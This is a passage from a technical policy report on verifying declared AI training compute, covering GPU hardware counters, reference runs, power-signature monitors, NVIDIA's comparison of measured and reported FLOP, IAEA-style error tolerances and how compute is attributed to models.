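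Many software frameworks for training models apply such a formula automatically and log the result. The verifier then doesn't have to collect every dimension of the model, but any mistake in the formula affects the logged count. Pedersen and colleagues found two large mistakes of this kind in NVIDIA's own jobs. Epoch AI warns that profilers that estimate FLOP from a model's code tend to overcount or undercount, and ignore operations that their programmers never included.

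### Reference runs and re-execution

A reference run avoids most of these problems. The verifier runs the declared code for a few hundred steps on similar chips, reads the hardware counters, and multiplies the FLOP per step by the number of steps in the full job. The result includes recomputation and padding, so nobody has to predict them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) includes this among its suggestions for counting a declared job's operations.

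The reference has to resemble the job closely. NVIDIA's matrix library selects kernels according to the chip, the number format and the size of each matrix, so padding may differ on another chip or software version. Dividing the model among fewer chips also changes the matrices each chip multiplies.

If the reference run and the full run use identical chips, the verifier can compare cycles directly. The tensor pipe should be active for the same number of cycles per step throughout the full run as in the reference run. This tests whether the job matches its description without converting cycles to FLOP, which would introduce uncertainty about number formats. The verifier still needs the conversion to compare the job with a legal threshold.

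Re-execution sets the expected count by repeating samples of the actual run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that operators keep a registry of training transcripts. Each transcript contains checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, and everything needed to repeat the training between them. The verifier picks neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them with counters switched on. Samples from the whole run would reveal changes that a reference run of the first few hundred steps would miss, such as a longer context in the final weeks. They also provide an independent check that the training happened as described.

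This method requires the most from the prover because the transcripts contain its model and data. Scher and Thiergart would therefore repeat the work only in a data centre that both parties trust not to leak. They estimated in 2024 that partial re-execution would take one to five years to develop.

### Signatures recorded under temporary code access

Scher and Thiergart also describe a method that needs no expected count. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while an inspector with access to the code confirms what is running. The inspector records readings such as power draw, numerical precision and network activity, and trains a classifier on them. After that, the inspector needs to see the code again only if later readings depart from the pattern or the operator's usual workloads change.

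In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea with a probe on the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. The declared work consisted of idling and the two stages of running a language model: reading a prompt (prefill) and generating an answer (decode). Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work and used separate recordings to set an alarm threshold. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, although none of the recordings used to build it included training. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except about half an hour of that time.

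The main danger for an honest prover is an incomplete reference. When Kimpson used only recordings of decode, the monitor gave alarms during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice quickly. A subtler mistake was to include idle time when setting the threshold but not when fitting the model. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor gave no alarms during declared work but also missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends testing every monitor on known training before relying on a lack of alarms. A dishonest operator could also corrupt the reference, so the verifier has to control how it is recorded.

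Signatures also vary from day to day. With a reference taken from about four minutes of one decode run, the monitor flagged 11 percent of the rest of that run and 29 percent of decode on other days, so inspectors would need recordings from several sessions. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and ordinary non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters. An operator with hundreds of different workloads would have to record each one.

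### Three accounting methods

The verifier uses the expected counts for individual jobs in compute accounting, which means checking that the declared jobs add up to the total computation a set of chips performed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with external sensors, such as power meters on the servers.

**Assuming efficient execution.** The verifier counts the hours for which the chips were active, and works out how many of those hours the declared jobs needed:

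chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

The verifier deliberately assumes a high MFU. If the assumed MFU were too low, a prover that ran its declared jobs more efficiently than expected would have hours left over for undeclared work.

**Capping the ratio of executed to model FLOP.** The verifier estimates executed FLOP from power draw and other measurements, and compares the estimate with

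executed FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × HFU / MFU

Here the cautious choice is a low ratio. The lowest possible value is 1, which allows for no recomputation.

**Matching physical signatures.** The verifier counts the chip-hours whose power draw or data traffic follows the pattern expected for a verified job:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with an expected physical signature

Cautious assumptions in the first two methods can leave an honest prover with computation it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an MFU that developers can achieve in practice and offering provers technical help to reach it. The agreement could also forbid provers to exceed the assumed value of the capped ratio. Setting that value at 1 would ban recomputation and make training considerably less efficient. It would have little effect on the efficiency of inference, which normally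 involves no recomputation.

Hardware counters change the capped-ratio method most. With a power meter, the verifier has to estimate how many operations a chip performs per joule, which depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed, temperature and wear. Counters replace that estimate with a much more accurate one. The ratio no longer needs a cap, because a reference run can measure it for the particular job.

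Counters measure utilisation, so the verifier does not have to assume it. The efficient-execution method then becomes a cross-check, because chip-hours can still reveal machines whose readings are missing. Signature matching can also use tensor pipe activity. However, the prover has to supply the counter readings, unlike power readings, which a verifier can take with its own meter.

### The accounts of a 10,000-GPU run

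Suppose a developer declares a dense model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens. It used 10,000 H100s and 16-bit numbers, and achieved an MFU of 40 percent. The model FLOP are

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24.

At 40 percent of their peak, the chips perform about 4.0 × 10^18 model FLOP per second, so the run takes about 28 days, or 6.74 million chip-hours. The developer recomputes all activations, and padding adds 2.5 percent.

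| Component | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Model FLOP | 9.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Full recomputation | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.28 × 10^25 |
| Padding | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.31 × 10^25 |

As with the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, the counters read above the EU's threshold although the model FLOP are below it. Scher and Thiergart warn of the same problem, using the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. That gap is larger than one full recomputation would produce.

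A verifier without counters might assume that the job ran efficiently, at an MFU of 50 percent. The declared job would then account for 5.39 million chip-hours and leave 1.35 million, or 20 percent of the total, unexplained. Those hours would be enough for another 2.4 × 10^24 model FLOP at that efficiency, so the verifier could not rule out a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 model FLOP, even though the developer has hidden nothing.

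With counters, the share of executed FLOP left unexplained depends on the assumed ratio of executed to model FLOP. A ratio of 1 leaves 27 percent unexplained. A ratio of 4/3 allows for recomputation and leaves only the padding, about 2.4 percent, which is still more than four times the training compute of the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's worked example. A ratio of 1.37, measured in a reference run, would account for nearly all of the executed FLOP.

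The count in this example also depends on the formula, because 6ND ignores attention. If the model were 16,384 wide and trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens, attention would add 4 to 8 percent, and even 4 percent would bring the model FLOP to about 10^25. The developer could cite the Commission's approximation to support 9.6 × 10^24, and a verifier with a more detailed formula could reasonably disagree.

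### Mixture-of-experts models and mixed precision

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. Using the total number of parameters would make the expected count far too high.

Padding is harder to predict because the number of tokens sent to each expert changes from step to step. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) compares several ways to run the experts. The simplest reserves the same number of rows for each expert and fills the unused rows with padding. If eight experts share 8,000 tokens and each has 1,250 rows, a fifth of the rows are padding. Another handles each expert's tokens separately and pads them to a multiple of 128 rows.

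*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes similar rounding for low-precision training. The 8-bit and 4-bit formats require multiples of 16 or 32 tokens, and the developers raised the multiple to 128 to use more efficient kernels. Rounding up to 128 adds about 64 rows per expert on average, which is 13 percent for an expert that receives around 500 tokens at a time and 1 percent for one that receives 5,000.

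Two developers could make the same declaration and train the same model but execute different numbers of FLOP because they use different kernels. For example, *TMA-Adaptive FP8 Grouped GEMM* (2025) presents an 8-bit kernel that does not need padded rows and produces results bit-for-bit identical to those of a kernel that does. Removing the padding may save fewer FLOP than the number of padded rows suggests, because GPU kernels still compute in tiles, so the verifier would have to measure the kernel actually used. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

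Mixed precision affects only how the counter reading is converted, not the expected model FLOP. The mix may change during a run, so the prover has to declare when each mix was in use. Pedersen and colleagues report that an NVIDIA team training a model on 6,144 GPUs switched several times from a mixture of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats to 16-bit alone for debugging. On an H100, applying the effective peak for 80 percent FP8 and 20 percent BF16 to a period of pure BF16 would overstate the total for that period by 67 percent.

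### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates several answers to each prompt, other software scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to favour the better ones. The generated answers are called rollouts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute as

2NT + 2NT + 6NT = 10NT,

where N is the number of active parameters and T the number of rollout tokens. The terms cover generating the answers, evaluating them with a reference copy of the model, and updating the model. Without a reference copy the total is 8NT. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds a term for a learned reward model that scores the answers. A 200-billion-parameter model that generated a trillion tokens would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the first formula, and a reward model of the same size would add about 4 × 10^23.

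The Commission's exclusion for reward models covers training them but does not mention running them. Conventions also differ for LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* assumes that a LoRA update takes at least 85 percent as much compute as a full update. Counting the matrix multiplications gives about 67 percent, because the chips can skip calculating changes to the fixed weights.

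The verifier cannot know the token count T in advance. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the larger of two models averaged about 3,700 tokens per answer, but some answers reached the 16,384-token limit. The prover would need to log the tokens generated, including those in discarded answers, and separately log the tokens used for updates.

Chip-hours are a particularly poor guide to this kind of training. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which generation took from about 70 to over 90 percent of the time in each training step, but it accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP in the 8NT formula. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the slow generation to memory, because the chip has to keep reloading the model's weights and stored context, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time.

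Suppose generation takes 80 percent of the time and updates take the other 20 percent, running at an MFU of 40 percent. Generation then runs at an MFU of about 3 percent, and the whole job averages 11 percent. A verifier who assumed 40 percent throughout would find nearly three-quarters of the chip-hours unexplained.

Counters avoid this error because they track activity instead of time, but the expected count still has to include padding. When a model generates text, its matrices may have only one row for each answer in progress, so padding can make up a large part of each tile. A useful reference run would therefore generate about as many answers at once as the real job did.

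### Restarts and failed runs

Large training runs often break down. Developers save checkpoints at intervals and resume from the latest one after a failure, so the chips repeat any steps completed since that checkpoint. The counters record both attempts, whereas 6ND counts each training token once.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a goodput of 77.0 percent for a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on steps that remain in the final training history. The chips spent part of the other 23 percent doing little arithmetic while they waited for a restart or loaded a checkpoint, and the rest doing steps that were later lost. Depending on how much of that time went to lost steps, the executed count could have been anywhere from 0 to about 30 percent higher than the retained steps required. The verifier therefore needs the number of repeated steps as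 well as the goodput.

A log of restarts would supply that number. Without a log, a simple estimate from *FFTrainer* (2025) is that each failure loses half a checkpoint interval of work on average. With hourly checkpoints and a failure every two days, the chips would repeat about 1 percent of their work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 23 failures during 55 days of training on 504 GPUs. An average of 0.98 hours was lost per failure, for a total of less than 2 percent of the period.

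This estimate does not hold when failures are more frequent than checkpoints. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures for clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes and a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly 33 minutes. If failures occurred at random and each one sent the whole job back to its last checkpoint, the chips would execute nearly three times as many steps as the job kept. A developer at that scale would need a better recovery method, and the verifier would need to know which method the developer used.

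Abandoned attempts can also use a lot of compute. The reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 46 percent more (2,472) with failed attempts included. The Commission's exclusion for failed experiments does not specifically address steps repeated after a hardware fault. If the prover lists abandoned attempts and repeated steps separately, the verifier can include them in the executed count and decide later whether they belong in the legal total.

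### Who would maintain the reference measurements

A verifier could do a new reference run for every declaration, but shared measurements would be cheaper and would help it recognise an implausible claim. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the achievable MFU from public and private data on similar jobs. Much of the private data belongs to the developers under inspection. Chip makers could measure their own products thoroughly, but they sell to those developers. A regulator would be more independent but would need its own engineers and access to each new generation of chips.

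One proposal would create a public body called the Open Compute Verification Observatory. Publicly funded computing centres would publish telemetry from AI jobs and descriptions of what the chips were doing, and researchers would use these records to test verification methods and develop common standards. The proposed starting point is Switzerland, where the Alps cluster has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and a public project used it to develop Apertus, a language model with open weights and training data. Public projects like this one have less to keep secret than commercial developers and work at a much larger scale than most individual researchers.

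Participation would be voluntary, so the observatory would mostly collect data from organisations that nobody suspects. Governments might also mistake a voluntary scheme for adequate verification. The observatory could still supply reference data for cooperative provers, who need a reliable record of how ordinary jobs behave.

The proposal begins with basic readings such as power, clock speed and temperature, which would not be enough to set expected FLOP counts. The centres would also have to publish tensor pipe activity, number formats, token counts, recomputation settings, restart logs and software versions. They would have to repeat the measurements as chips and kernels changed, since results from the GH200 might not apply to the GB200. Kimpson has released the recordings from the signature test, but they cover only one GPU.

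## How closely measured and expected counts agree

NVIDIA has compared counter readings with software counts on hundreds of its own training jobs. The two differed by about a quarter on average, although nobody was trying to hide anything. Some of the difference came from mistakes in the software counts, and much of the rest has no published explanation.

### NVIDIA's comparison of 608 jobs

Pedersen and colleagues studied 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users, had 80 distinct configurations and used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. All ran on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, which calculates a job's FLOP from the model's design. Dividing that count by the elapsed time and the chips' 16-bit peak gave the MFU. To get the measured figure, OFU, the researchers read tensor pipe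 activity and clock speed every 30 seconds and averaged the result over all the job's GPUs. Both figures are shares of the same peak, so for a job in 16-bit numbers, OFU divided by MFU equals measured FLOP divided by reported FLOP.

Mean MFU was 25.1 percent and mean OFU was 25.0 percent, largely because high and low errors cancelled. A verifier who compared only these averages would have missed the differences on individual jobs, which averaged 6.2 percentage points, or about a quarter of the mean utilization. The two figures differed by more than 10 points on roughly a fifth of the jobs, and by more than 20 points on 6.7 percent of them.

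The correlation between the two figures was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 means they are unrelated. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers removed 82 jobs for which they knew the framework had miscounted FLOP. The paper's abstract reports 0.78 as the correlation for all 608 jobs, but it applies only to the remaining 526.

The size of the gap between measured and expected FLOP counts is more useful to a verifier than their correlation. If every job had recomputed all its activations, the two counts could have correlated perfectly even with the measured count a third above the expected one.

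| GPUs | Jobs | Mean MFU (%) | Mean gap and its spread (percentage points) | Gap as share of MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7 | 7.5 ± 3.9 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 12.2 ± 2.0 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6 | 2.2 ± 2.4 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3 | 4.5 ± 2.9 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1 | 9.1 ± 4.9 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1 | 18.0 ± 14.4 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9 | 3.6 ± 2.2 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2 | 3.6 ± 0.1 | 15% |
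| 768 | 57 | 16.9 | 1.2 ± 0.7 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0 | 4.1 ± 0.7 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6 | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 11% |

The counts agreed more closely on most of the largest jobs. In every group with at least 768 GPUs, the average gap was under 5 points, or between 2 and 12 percent of the reported count. The 64-GPU jobs agreed about as closely, so size may not be the reason. Teams that run large jobs may take more care over the formula.

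The 288-GPU group had the largest absolute gap between measured and expected counts, and one of the miscounts explains it. Without that group, the average gap falls to about 4.8 points, which is still a fifth of the typical count.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from wrong formulas in the framework, not from the counters. That is true of the cases they describe, but about 88 jobs, or 16.7 percent of those left after the exclusions, still had gaps of more than 10 points. Recomputation may explain some of these gaps and number formats others. The researchers calculated MFU from the 16-bit peak for every job, so a job run entirely in FP8 would have had an MFU twice its OFU even if both counts were perfect.

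### Three miscounts

The 288-GPU miscount involved a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. To save computation, the model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula assumed that the experts processed all 2,048 numbers, which inflated the total about threefold. The framework reported an MFU of 54.27 percent, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in NVIDIA's clusters, but the counters showed 25.58 percent.

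Correcting the formula reduced the reported figure to 18.45 percent, which left the measured count 39 percent higher than the reported one. Before the correction, the reported count had been higher, by a larger margin. Recomputing all activations, plus 4 percent of padding, would produce the 39 percent gap, but the researchers do not say whether the job recomputed its activations.

In the second case, the models had 8 billion parameters and mixed several kinds of layer, including attention, mixture-of-experts layers and Mamba layers, which process a sequence without comparing every pair of tokens. The version of Megatron-LM in use had no formula for such hybrids and counted every layer as attention followed by an ordinary dense layer. It reported 24.51 percent, while the measured figure was 15.56 percent. After programmers gave each kind of layer its own formula, later runs of a similar model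 on 1,536 GPUs reported 17.8 to 18.0 percent, and the counters showed 18.5 to 18.7 percent.

The third was an image and video generation model, trained on 256 GB200s and not part of the 608-job comparison. The framework reported 26 percent and the counters showed 34 percent. The job recomputed all its activations, but the framework's formula didn't count that work. Including it raised the reported figure to 33 percent.

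| Job | Reported | Measured | Reported after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, 288 GPUs | 54.27% | 25.58% | 18.45% |
| Hybrid models | 24.51% | 15.56% | 17.8–18.0% in later runs, against 18.5–18.7% measured |
| Image and video model, 256 GPUs | 26% | 34% | 33% |

For a regulator, the last case is a difference of convention, although Pedersen and colleagues treat it as an error like the other two. The 26 percent figure was the right basis for the EU's legal total, which may leave out recomputation, but comparison with the counters required the 33 percent figure.

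The first two cases show that an honest declaration can be far off. With the 288-GPU job's formula, a developer whose run took 4 × 10^24 FLOP would declare nearly 1.2 × 10^25 and mistakenly place itself above the EU's threshold. An inflated declaration also weakens compute accounting, because it appears to account for computation that the job never performed. NVIDIA makes both the chips and the framework, so a developer with less expertise could easily make similar mistakes.

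The counters revealed all three gaps without any information about the models, but someone had to examine how the framework counted FLOPs to find the causes. The verifier also needs its own method for calculating the expected count. If it used the same version of Megatron-LM as the developer, it would reproduce the developer's error and could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

Many developers may have no software count to declare. When NVIDIA's team reviewed the company's clusters, only about 20 percent of workloads reported an MFU, because each training codebase needed its own changes to produce one.

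### A month of training on 6,144 GPUs

The 6,144-GPU job mentioned earlier provides a better test of a single large run. An NVIDIA team trained a hybrid mixture-of-experts language model on GB200s, switching between mixed precision and 16-bit numbers. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with MFU over 711 hours of training, using the effective peak for the mix of formats.

The correlation between the measured and expected figures was 0.718 moment by moment. Averaging both over each of the run's 174 jobs raised it to 0.977. The jobs lasted about four hours on average, long enough for most errors from clock readings and brief changes in the workload to cancel.

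The two figures also agreed to within one percentage point on average, both in mixed precision and in the 16-bit periods. The researchers plotted both figures relative to the run's mean MFU but did not report that mean, so the error as a share of the count is unknown.

Conditions favoured close agreement, because one team ran the same model for a month and the researchers knew when it changed number formats. Changing formats may also have raised the correlation, since MFU and OFU were both higher in the 16-bit periods. Even so, this run resembles a large declared training job more closely than most of the 608 runs do.

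### An estimate from power draw

A verifier without access to tensor pipe activity could try to estimate FLOP from the energy a chip uses. One researcher tested this on two V100s, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2017, by training small transformers in 88 configurations that varied the width, depth, context length and other settings. The simplest version of the estimator was

FLOP = (E − P × t) / e

where E is the energy used above the idle level, P a fixed overhead in watts, t the duration and e the energy per operation. The researcher fitted P and e on two-thirds of the configurations and tested the result on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

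The median error was 12.9 percent. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the GPUs raised it to 15.1 percent, but a small neural network that used all three signals reduced it to 10.4 percent. It rose to about 25 percent when the researcher chose workloads to mislead the estimator.

The 10.4 percent is smaller than the average gap of about 25 percent in NVIDIA's 608 jobs, but the tests were very different. The V100 researcher compared each estimate with an exact count calculated from the matrix sizes, whereas NVIDIA compared its readings with framework counts that were sometimes badly wrong. On single multiplications of known size, the counters were much more accurate than the power estimator.

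All 88 configurations used 16-bit numbers and kept the GPUs busy at least 80 percent of the time. Other work could be harder to estimate. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) covers only jobs limited by arithmetic, because a chip waiting for data from memory can stay active while its MFU falls, so power and MFU may not rise together. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is often limited by memory.

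### From error to tolerance

Some gap will remain in any comparison, so the verifier has to decide how much to accept. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when they check that nobody has removed plutonium or uranium from a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses a quantity called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

where P_B is the stock at the start of a period, X the additions, Y the removals and P_E the stock at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be present according to the plant's records. If the material consists of countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. If it is a powder or a solution, every measurement has some error, and inspectors expect a MUF that is not exactly zero.

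FLOP totals are more like powders than fuel assemblies. The equivalent quantity is

unexplained FLOP = measured count − expected count.

A positive MUF means that material is missing, whereas a positive unexplained count means that the chips did more work than the declaration accounts for.

The IAEA combines the errors of all the measurements into a standard error for material unaccounted for (MUF), and typically regards a result as significant if it is more than two or three standard errors from zero. A lower threshold catches more real losses but also produces more false alarms.

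A verifier of compute claims can set the tolerance in the same way. Suppose that the measured count has a standard error of 3 percent and that the errors follow a normal distribution. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of honest jobs, the verifier sets the tolerance at 1.645 standard errors, or 4.9 percent above the expected count. An undeclared excess of exactly 4.9 percent would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to be negative as positive. To catch the excess 95 percent of the time, it has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

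smallest detectable excess = (1.645 + 1.645) × 3% ≈ 9.9%

With a 3 percent error, the verifier can reliably detect undeclared work only if it amounts to at least about a tenth of the expected count. The verifier would miss a 3 percent excess about three times in four.

| Standard error | Tolerance for 5% false alarms | Smallest excess detected 95% of the time | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
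| 1% | 1.6% | 3.3% | IAEA's expected error for plutonium reprocessing |
| 3% | 4.9% | 9.9% | The example above |
| 15% | 25% | 49% | Power estimator on the V100s |
| 31% | 51% | 102% | NVIDIA's 608 jobs, with framework counts unchecked |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they assume a normal distribution to convert a median error and an average gap into standard errors. But they show how much detection depends on the expected count. A verifier who accepted framework figures without checking them could reliably detect undeclared work only if it was about as large as the declared job.

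Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate may be too high. Over the two weeks of NVIDIA's comparison, it would have led to about 30 investigations of honest jobs. The IAEA gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable rate. That rate would have reduced the investigations to about six, but with a 3 percent error it would raise the smallest detectable excess to 11.9 percent.

In the first two miscounts, the measured count was below the declared one, so a verifier who looked only for excess work would have missed both. Checking for shortfalls as well, at the same overall false-alarm rate, raises the tolerance to 5.9 percent and the smallest detectable gap to 10.8 percent.

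How much undetected work is acceptable is a policy question. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's technical advisers worked for several years to quantify the agency's safeguards objective. They identified four quantities to define: the amount of material that matters, how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. Compute laws set thresholds for whole models but do not specify how much unexplained computation would matter.

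Agreement between measured and expected counts should be stated in FLOP as well as a percentage, because the same percentage of a larger run is more computation. A tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a separate model up to the EU's threshold. Large plants that process plutonium have a similar problem. If a plant processes 5,000 kg a year with a standard error of 1 percent, the error is 50 kg, while inspectors treat 8 kg as a significant quantity. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at high-throughput plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

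### Random and systematic error

Longer monitoring reduces only part of the error. IAEA guidance distinguishes random error, which varies around zero from one measurement to the next, from systematic error, which stays the same when inspectors repeat the measurement. Averaging reduces the first but has no effect on the second. For a run with n independent readings, the standard error of the total is

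σ = √(σ_r² / n + σ_s²)

where σ_r is the random error of one reading and σ_s the systematic error, both as percentages.

Clock snapshots are a source of random error. Suppose each has a standard error of 15 percent and the verifier takes one every 30 seconds for 28 days. Averaging the 80,640 readings reduces the random error to about 0.05 percent. If there is also a systematic error of 3 percent, more readings would not reduce it, and the total error would stay at 3 percent. Systematic errors can come from a wrong number format, an omitted recomputation or a mistake in the framework's formula.

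NVIDIA's results suggest that much of the disagreement on large jobs is systematic. The nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs had an average gap of 1.5 points, with a spread of only 0.2, so nearly all were off by the same amount. The groups with 736, 1,024 and 2,944 GPUs show a similar pattern. Many of these jobs were probably repeats of the same configuration, since the 608 jobs used only 80 configurations.

A constant error is easier to correct than an unpredictable one. The IAEA estimates systematic errors by measuring standards (samples of known content) and then adjusts its results. A reference run of the declared code can serve as the standard for compute.

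In the groups with at least 736 GPUs, the spread of the gap was between 0.4 and 4 percent of the average MFU. Pedersen and colleagues do not report whether the errors within each group were all in the same direction. If they were, removing the constant part would leave an error of about 0.4 to 4 percent. A standard error of 3 percent is therefore a reasonable target for familiar jobs, though nobody has shown that a verifier could achieve it on a new kind of model.

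Adding up results over many jobs can also help. The IAEA sums material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods to find losses too small to notice in any one of them. If 20 jobs of equal size each had an independent error of 3 percent, the error in their total would be 0.7 percent, and the verifier could detect an excess of 2.2 percent of the total. If all 20 used the same faulty formula, the errors would not cancel, and adding up the results would not help.

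### Investigating a gap

A gap beyond the tolerance warrants questions but does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, which might have been enough to resolve the three miscounts. The next step would be a focused investigation of the job or data centre concerned, with more frequent sampling. Because such investigations are costly, they would give honest provers a reason to count carefully. The verifier would reserve more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties for more serious cases.

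A nuclear case shows why the verifier should check the expected count before accusing anyone. In January 2003, Japanese government scientists said a reprocessing plant at Tokai should have produced 206 kg more plutonium than it had. The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes since 1977, so the gap was about 3 percent. The head of the IAEA said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, and that it was helping the operators introduce better measurement techniques, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

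Three months later, the government reduced the gap to 59 kg, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported. The other 147 kg had come from a computational error. The remaining gap was less than 1 percent of the plutonium extracted, but still more than seven times the 8 kg that inspectors treat as significant.

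## Which chips and which job a count belongs to

A counter reading covers one chip over one interval. To check a claim about the compute used for a model, somebody has to add up readings from perhaps tens of thousands of chips, several data centres and months of work on earlier models. Even if every reading is correct, the total can be wrong because the verifier added the wrong readings.

### Records that connect chips to a model

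Four records determine which readings belong in the total.

| Record | What it contains | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The type, location and owner of each chip | Readings from unlisted chips never enter the total |
| Scheduler records | Which chips worked on which job | The total includes another job's work or omits some of this one's |
| Start and end times | The intervals that belong to each job | Work from before or after the job enters the total |
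| Lineage | The models and data that each job used, and the jobs that produced them | Earlier computation goes missing or counts twice |

The total for a model is then

C = Σ_j Σ_(i,t) F(i,t)

where F(i,t) is the number of FLOP that chip i performed in interval t. The inner sum covers the chips and intervals assigned to job j, and the outer sum covers every job that the law counts towards the model.

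Large developers probably hold most of this information already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that frontier companies are likely to track their compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, and that the main difficulty is sorting its uses into categories, such as pre-training, experiments, internal use of models and serving customers.

The timing of readings matters little for long jobs. With one reading every 30 seconds, the start and end of a job together add at most a minute of uncertainty, which is 0.0025 percent of a 28-day run but up to 20 percent of a five-minute job. Spare chips need more care, because when a chip fails partway through a run, its work moves to a spare, and the verifier needs the readings from both.

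Cumulative counters provide a check on the scheduler's records. The increase in a chip's count over a month should equal the sum of the increases during its declared jobs. If the monthly figure is larger, the chip did work the scheduler did not log, such as a test an engineer started by hand.

That check works only for chips in the inventory. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared uses of declared clusters from undeclared clusters, and would have organisations report both what they own and how they use it. A registry of individual chips isn't strictly necessary for this, but it makes the reports easier to check. An honest developer could still leave out machines that it rents.

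Small omissions of both kinds could add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, for example by halving the threshold for each check. A verifier who wanted to detect 10^25 undeclared FLOP would then look for 5 × 10^24 on the declared chips and separately for undeclared clusters that could perform the same amount.

### One corpus and four models

Even complete records don't settle how much of an earlier job belongs to a particular model. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Pleias and several universities, gives an unusually full account of a small project. The researchers used language models to write a training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, then trained four models on it. They collected the records of every related job from Slurm, a widely used scheduler. The jobs took 16,044 GPU-hours on H100s, including 10,804 for generating text and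 4,936 for training.

Producing the final corpus took 6,145 GPU-hours. The researchers divided this equally among the four models, so each received a share of 1,536 hours. One of them, with about 600 million parameters, needed another 843 hours of training. Its total depends on the treatment of the corpus:

| Treatment of the corpus | GPU-hours for the 600-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 843 |
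| Count a quarter of it | 2,379 |
| Count all of it | 6,988 |

The researchers released the corpus publicly, so the European Commission's rules would allow them to leave out the compute that generated it. If they had kept the corpus private, that compute would count. The Commission's annex does not mention dividing the compute among several models, so the largest figure would probably apply. The counter readings would be the same whether the corpus was public or private.

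Counting the whole corpus for every model is reasonable for a legal threshold, because each model benefited from all of it. But adding the four totals would count the corpus four times and include work the chips never did. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a setup with the same problem, in which a large model generates answers once per dataset and those answers are reused to train smaller models of several sizes. A verifier therefore needs a legal total for each model and a separate sum for compute accounting, in which each operation is counted only once.

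Counters would also have improved the FLOP estimate. The Pleias researchers did not track utilisation for every job, so they assumed an MFU of 20 percent and estimated 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the corpus.

### The FLOP log

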